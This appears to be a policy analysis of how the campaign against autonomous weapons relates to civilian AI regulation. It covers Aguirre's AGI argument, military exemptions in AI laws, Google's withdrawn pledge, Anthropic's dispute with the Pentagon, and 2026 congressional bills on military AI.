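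Parallel talks give governments another chance if one set fails, but they also cost money and can produce conflicting rules. These problems are worst for small foreign ministries. Panama told the September meeting that Geneva's disarmament calendar was already crowded and proposed limiting the expert group to five days a year if it was only going to repeat old discussions. For larger governments, ten days of meetings a year can hardly have prevented work on other military AI, and the REAIM summits began while the CCW talks were still going on.

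Moving or widening the debate could bring in new participants, but SIPRI warned that it could also make powerful states less willing to take part. The REAIM summits show that this can happen even without binding rules, since neither China nor the United States endorsed the latest one. Both countries still attend the CCW, as do Russia and India, and all four joined the consensus there in September 2026.

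The General Assembly's 193 members include countries outside the CCW, and a two-thirds majority can outvote opponents. But a larger group needs more time to reach a shared understanding of the technology. The resolutions on military AI passed easily because they asked governments for their views and did not tell them what to do.

These trade-offs make it unlikely that the CCW talks prevented a treaty on military AI. A government that refuses to restrict weapons that act without human approval has even less reason to restrict software that leaves the approval to an officer. The talks may have made it harder to start other negotiations on autonomous weapons, because several governments insisted that the expert group finish its work before a parallel process began. But there is little sign that the talks blocked proposals on decision-support systems.

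A more serious risk is that the campaign helps to legitimise targeting software. Campaigners have spent more than ten years persuading governments that the important question is whether a human controls the use of force. Defenders of the software can now answer that a human does, and both the Israeli army and Anthropic's chief executive have stressed that people make the final decision. They might have said the same without the campaign, since commanders have always been responsible for approving attacks. But if the experts who start drafting in 2027 define human control so loosely that a 20-second check qualifies, armies will be able to cite an international text to defend such checks.

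## Has the autonomous weapons campaign helped or hindered civilian AI regulation?

The talks on autonomous weapons and military AI don't cover the software that hospitals, banks and employers buy, or the general-purpose models that companies sell to any customer. Some supporters of a weapons treaty still hoped it would prepare governments to regulate these systems. One concern, however, is that a separate process for weapons lets lawmakers exempt armies from general AI laws.

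### A rehearsal for general AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, set out the hopeful case in 2020. His larger concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Controlling it might require rival powers to cooperate, and he did not expect the methods and institutions for this to appear from nowhere. Governments could develop them by dealing with autonomous weapons first. He saw several parallels:

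- Countries or companies that fear coming second have a reason to neglect safety.
- Governments and armies are certain to be involved in autonomous weapons. Governments are also likely to be involved in AGI, and armies may be. Secrecy is likely in both fields.
- Both kinds of system may behave in ways their operators cannot predict, especially when they meet a rival's system.
- It is unclear who should answer for a harmful decision that software made.
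- Early versions are dangerous because they work badly, and later ones because they work well. A crude drone might mistake a bus for a tank, while a good one could find and kill everyone on a list.

Aguirre also thought military powers could agree most easily on autonomous weapons, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race, the public disliked the weapons, and few companies had a stake in them. Civilian bodies such as the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, avoid military questions to make agreement easier, so in his view they would gain little practice in handling the disputes over power and security that a race for AGI would cause. He did not want to ban every autonomous weapon. He thought a ban should start with cheap drones that hunt people, and that defences against missiles should probably stay legal.

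One critic replied that civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connections would be easier places to start than weapons, where defence companies and fears about national security would get in the way. Aguirre answered that few politicians care about international agreements on those subjects, and that success there would not show that military powers can restrain themselves. He was right that an easy agreement proves less, but he now appears to have underestimated how hard it would be to start with weapons. The United States and Russia still oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons, and AI companies now compete for military contracts.

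Others worried that a failed or useless treaty could hinder wider AI regulation. A rule that keeps a human "in the loop" might change nothing if the human presses a confirm button all day. Agreeing to it could leave governments with less goodwill for AGI, and campaigners who had promoted it might lose the trust they would need later. Aguirre doubted that goodwill runs out this way and expected each agreement to make the next easier, though he allowed that goodwill might be used up like political capital in a parliament.

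The landmine and cluster munition treaties support Aguirre's view of what happens after a campaign succeeds. The effects of failure are harder to judge, but European lawmakers did not need a weapons treaty before regulating AI, and slow progress in the Geneva weapons talks did not deter them from adopting the EU's AI Act in 2024.

The most serious objection is that a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool if powerful AGI comes from civilian work. One critic gave at least a 30 per cent chance that the first such system would come from work on science, engineering or commercial services. Aguirre accepted that in that case the weapons work would matter less and civilian bodies would matter more, but he wanted to prepare for both possibilities. Private companies have since built the most capable general models, so the civilian case is now the more likely one.

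Checking compliance would also be different for autonomous weapons and AGI. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its software lets it attack without approval, so monitoring autonomous weapons could not start with the hardware. Training a leading general model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, and a scheme for monitoring AGI could start by counting them. The two problems become more alike once a company has trained its model, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

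When asked whether the landmine treaty had taught anyone much about coordinating on AGI, Aguirre preferred the Biological Weapons Convention as a comparison. The convention is an awkward choice because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Aguirre also credited it with keeping biotechnology from becoming known for horrifying weapons, which benefits the civilian industry but doesn't regulate it.

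### From the weapons letter to superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's history is a test of the rehearsal argument, because the institute has campaigned on both autonomous weapons and AI safety more widely. It took up the wider cause first. *AI Weapons* (2015), a blog post from that summer, describes the institute's letter on autonomous weapons as a sequel to an earlier open letter on safe AI, which had already helped to launch almost 40 research projects. Supporters of the earlier cause then backed the weapons campaign.

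The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the weapons letter at a conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. Tegmark (2015) counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories in *Open letter on AI weapons*. The number of researchers later reached 2,981. In the letter, published by the Future of Life Institute (2015), the researchers compared themselves to the chemists, biologists and physicists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers.

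The signatories also warned that AI weapons could cause a public backlash that would hold back useful AI. They therefore wanted a narrow ban partly to protect civilian research from interference, which is nearly the opposite of Aguirre's later argument. Both arguments could be sincere, because few people in 2015 were asking for limits on civilian AI.

The institute turned to such limits later. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, the institute lobbied for rules on general-purpose models, which the European Commission's first draft had not covered. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly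 agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it.

Some people and methods were the same throughout. Russell signed the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, and all the appeals relied on the authority of well-known scientists. But the institute had used an open letter before it took up weapons, so it cannot have learned the method from the weapons campaign. It may have gained experience of diplomats and international meetings from that campaign. The more obvious cause of the 2023 letter was the release of ChatGPT four months earlier, which persuaded many people that advanced AI was close. The institute was founded to reduce the risks of powerful technology, and would probably have responded to ChatGPT even if it had never campaigned on weapons.

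### Weapons treaties as models

The later appeals do not cite weapons bans, which suggests that the bans had not become a template for controlling AI. The 2023 letter's examples of technologies that society had held back were human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, eugenics, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The 2025 statement is only one sentence long and mentions no precedent.

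A separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, does cite weapons treaties as precedents. Its organisers launched it during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* reports their argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which both date from the Cold War, show what hostile governments can agree on. One supporter, Ahmet Üzümcü, used to run the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. The organisers' examples of possible red lines include lethal autonomous weapons and letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, so the weapons ban is one part of a wider programme.

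Critics of the appeal have questioned its choice of the Biological Weapons Convention because one of the treaty's main sponsors secretly broke it. The treaty shows that rivals can sign an agreement, but gives little reason to think they will keep it. The same problem weakens Aguirre's comparison.

Other proposals use weapons treaties differently, to define what AI systems must not do. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by a group of scientists from several countries, would forbid AI systems that help people violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. This is a modest but practical kind of spillover, because the drafters do not have to decide again which weapons are unacceptable. The rule would apply to commercial chatbots as well as military systems.

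*AI red lines*, a research agenda for people working on the idea, presents the lessons of earlier agreements as a subject that still needs research. Its questions include why governments adopted some agreements quickly and others slowly, and which country might champion an AI agreement, as Canada did for landmines. The agenda is also meant to show diplomats that they are "not starting from scratch".

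Proposals for AI treaties are most often modelled on the nuclear and biological treaties, which the superpowers negotiated for their own security. They seldom mention the landmine and cluster munition bans, where campaigners had most influence. This makes sense, because a treaty on the most advanced AI would accomplish little without the few countries able to build it. But it also makes the proposals weak evidence for spillover from the humanitarian campaigns. They mostly cite earlier treaties as encouraging examples, and none has yet produced a treaty text with clauses that a researcher could trace to an earlier ban.

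### Why AI laws leave armies out

Three of the main international efforts to govern AI exclude military uses. If the talks on autonomous weapons had caused these exemptions, the campaign would have narrowed civilian-led regulation.

| Instrument | What it leaves out | Stated reason | Older basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | International law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for defence, and national security belongs to member states | The EU's founding treaties, and earlier laws such as the 1995 data protection directive |
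| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | National defence; members may also exempt activities that protect national security | The organisation's statute excludes defence | The statute of 1949 |
| UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 | Everything outside the "non-military domain" | No detailed reason in the mandate | A General Assembly resolution of March 2024, and the UN's separate disarmament committee |

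The simplest case is the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Under its 1949 statute, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of its work. The drafters of its AI convention copied this sentence almost word for word. They would have had to include a similar exclusion even if nobody had proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons.

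EU governments have kept most control over defence and national security. The 1995 data protection directive excluded defence and state security eighteen years before the campaign against killer robots began. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, excluded military systems by referring to the EU's separate rules on foreign and security policy.

The exemption for national security helps separate the two explanations. It covers intelligence agencies, including their surveillance software, which no weapons negotiation deals with. If lawmakers had exempted only what diplomats were handling elsewhere, they would have had no reason to exempt these agencies. The weapons talks could therefore explain only one part of the exemption, whereas governments' wish to control their own security explains both.

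The weapons talks may still have made the exemption easier to defend. The preamble to the final Act mentions "the use of lethal force" when it explains why international law is the better framework. International law governs such force but has no specific rules on autonomous weapons, and unfinished negotiations can make that gap look smaller than it is. However, the exemption did not depend on the passage about lethal force, because the preamble also relies on the EU's treaties.

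The Act's exemption for military AI covers only systems supplied exclusively for that purpose. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a supermarket, the supermarket's version must still comply with the Act.

The UN panel on AI is the best candidate for crowding out, because the General Assembly limited it to non-military AI. When the Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to assess research on AI's risks and benefits, it already had separate resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI. A diplomat could reasonably have said that military uses were being dealt with elsewhere. But the Assembly had set the same limit in March 2024, in an American-sponsored resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, before it had any resolution on military AI as a whole. It has also sent disarmament to a separate committee since its early years.

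Aguirre's remark about the OECD suggests another motive for limiting the UN panel. The United States, China and Russia can more easily accept a scientific body that leaves out military AI. Negotiating records could show whether this motive or the existing weapons talks mattered more. The best evidence for crowding out would be a record of a delegation dropping its request for the panel to study military AI because the CCW was dealing with it. Whatever the cause, the panel can assess the dangers of a general model but not the effects of an army using that model.

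### Google's pledge and its removal

Campaigners have also influenced civilian AI through the companies that make it. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used machine learning to find people and vehicles in drone video. After staff learned of the contract in early 2018, thousands signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. Sharkey's committee of academics, which had helped start the campaign against autonomous weapons, organised an open letter supporting the staff.

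In June Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles. It promised not to design weapons, or surveillance technology that violated international norms. It also promised to test its systems for safety, avoid unfair bias and protect privacy in all its AI work. A protest about one military contract had produced rules for the company's civilian products too. That December Google said it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition through its cloud service until it had worked through the policy questions.

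This is one of the clearest cases where opposition to a military use led to limits on civilian technology, but there are other possible explanations. Microsoft had published six AI principles that January without a comparable revolt, and civil liberties groups were attacking Amazon for selling facial recognition to the police. Google would probably have adopted some general principles before long even without the protest. The protest more clearly explains when Google adopted them and why they included a promise about weapons.

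The effect on the Pentagon was small. Google kept working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity, and Project Maven continued with other contractors. Palantir later supplied the Maven system that American forces used against Iran in 2026.

In February 2025 Google dropped its list of AI uses it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead in AI. The company still promised to respect international law and human rights. It had adopted the pledges on weapons and surveillance together less than seven years earlier, and could drop both without any legislature's consent.

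### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to enforce similar limits by contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the court's opinion, says the company loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. The Pentagon's use of AI in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, added to the tension.

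On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, the Pentagon said its guidelines already banned mass surveillance and weapons that kill without a human decision, while Anthropic thought those guidelines left loopholes. The Pentagon could argue that an elected government should decide how its military fights, and that commanders need software that will carry out any lawful order. Anthropic could argue that a supplier may choose what it sells, and that the government can buy from someone else.

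The courts have also disagreed. In August, District Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, finding that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unsettled contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think the law treated "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin's ruling remained in effect.

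Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In the latest assessment, from late November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings for the government three times since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

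The weapons campaign's part in this is uncertain. Anthropic set the same limit as the campaign, but Amodei's stated objection was that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Campaigners make that argument too, although their main one is that machines should never decide to kill. An AI company that worries about losing control of its models could reach the same position without the campaign's influence. Evidence of letters or meetings between campaigners and the staff who wrote Anthropic's terms would make the link more convincing.

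If the September ruling stands, companies may be less willing to set such limits, because the government can exclude a supplier for enforcing them. The designation doesn't stop Anthropic from restricting how civilian customers use Claude, but a company that depends on military revenue would have to weigh the risk of exclusion.

### From a contract dispute to bills in Congress

The dispute did lead to proposed legislation. Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported on 11 March that Senate Democrats were writing bills on the two subjects that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the first bill six days later. Her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026) says it would ban the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, from spying on Americans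 with AI and from using AI to launch nuclear weapons. Slotkin's reasoning resembled Aguirre's. She told Congress that it was behind in setting limits on AI and that "the first place to start should be at the Pentagon", according to MeriTalk.

Senator Adam Schiff's bill followed in June. It would give a named commander the final say over force used through autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and would make the Pentagon keep records of how its systems select targets. *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), published by his office, states that he consulted international humanitarian organisations, as well as industry and defence experts. This is the most direct sign that humanitarian organisations influenced the American proposals, although the office does not name them.

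The version with the best chance of becoming law is less strict. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee, with the agreement of its Republican majority, added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to the annual defence bill. Under these rules, described in Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record failures and near misses, and could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, which a critic such as Cooper could call legitimation.

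The committee's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", appears in a Pentagon directive first issued in November 2012. Human Rights Watch had published its call for a ban only two days earlier, too recently for the directive to be a response, so the standard did not come from the campaign. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite that directive. Liang attributes the interest in Congress to unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy, including the pressure on Anthropic. The bill on nuclear launches follows a similar ban that members of both parties proposed in 2023.

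Some of the proposals cover more than autonomous weapons. A bipartisan bill from July would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, for the first five years after enactment. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) notes that the bill exempts missile defence. The bill would regulate the decision-support systems that the CCW talks leave out. If it passed, a disagreement over autonomous weapons and surveillance would have led within months to a binding rule on military targeting software, which thirteen years of talks in Geneva have not produced.

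The limits on surveillance come closest to civilian life. Schiff's bill would restrict the Pentagon from buying personal data that companies collect from ordinary phones and websites, and would also cover help the Pentagon gives other federal agencies. Companies could still collect the data and sell it to other buyers. The Senate committee's text is less specific about surveillance than the Democrats' bills.

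Congress had not settled any of this by mid-October. The full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House committee's draft had given the Pentagon more freedom to write its own rules. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, still urged Congress that month to include firm limits.

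Another bipartisan proposal that October concerned commercial products directly. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors whose most advanced models the Pentagon already uses. Many civilian customers use models from the same companies, so reporting a fault to the Pentagon could make the product safer for them too. But the duty to report would come from a company's military contract, so it would not apply to a developer that sold only to hospitals.
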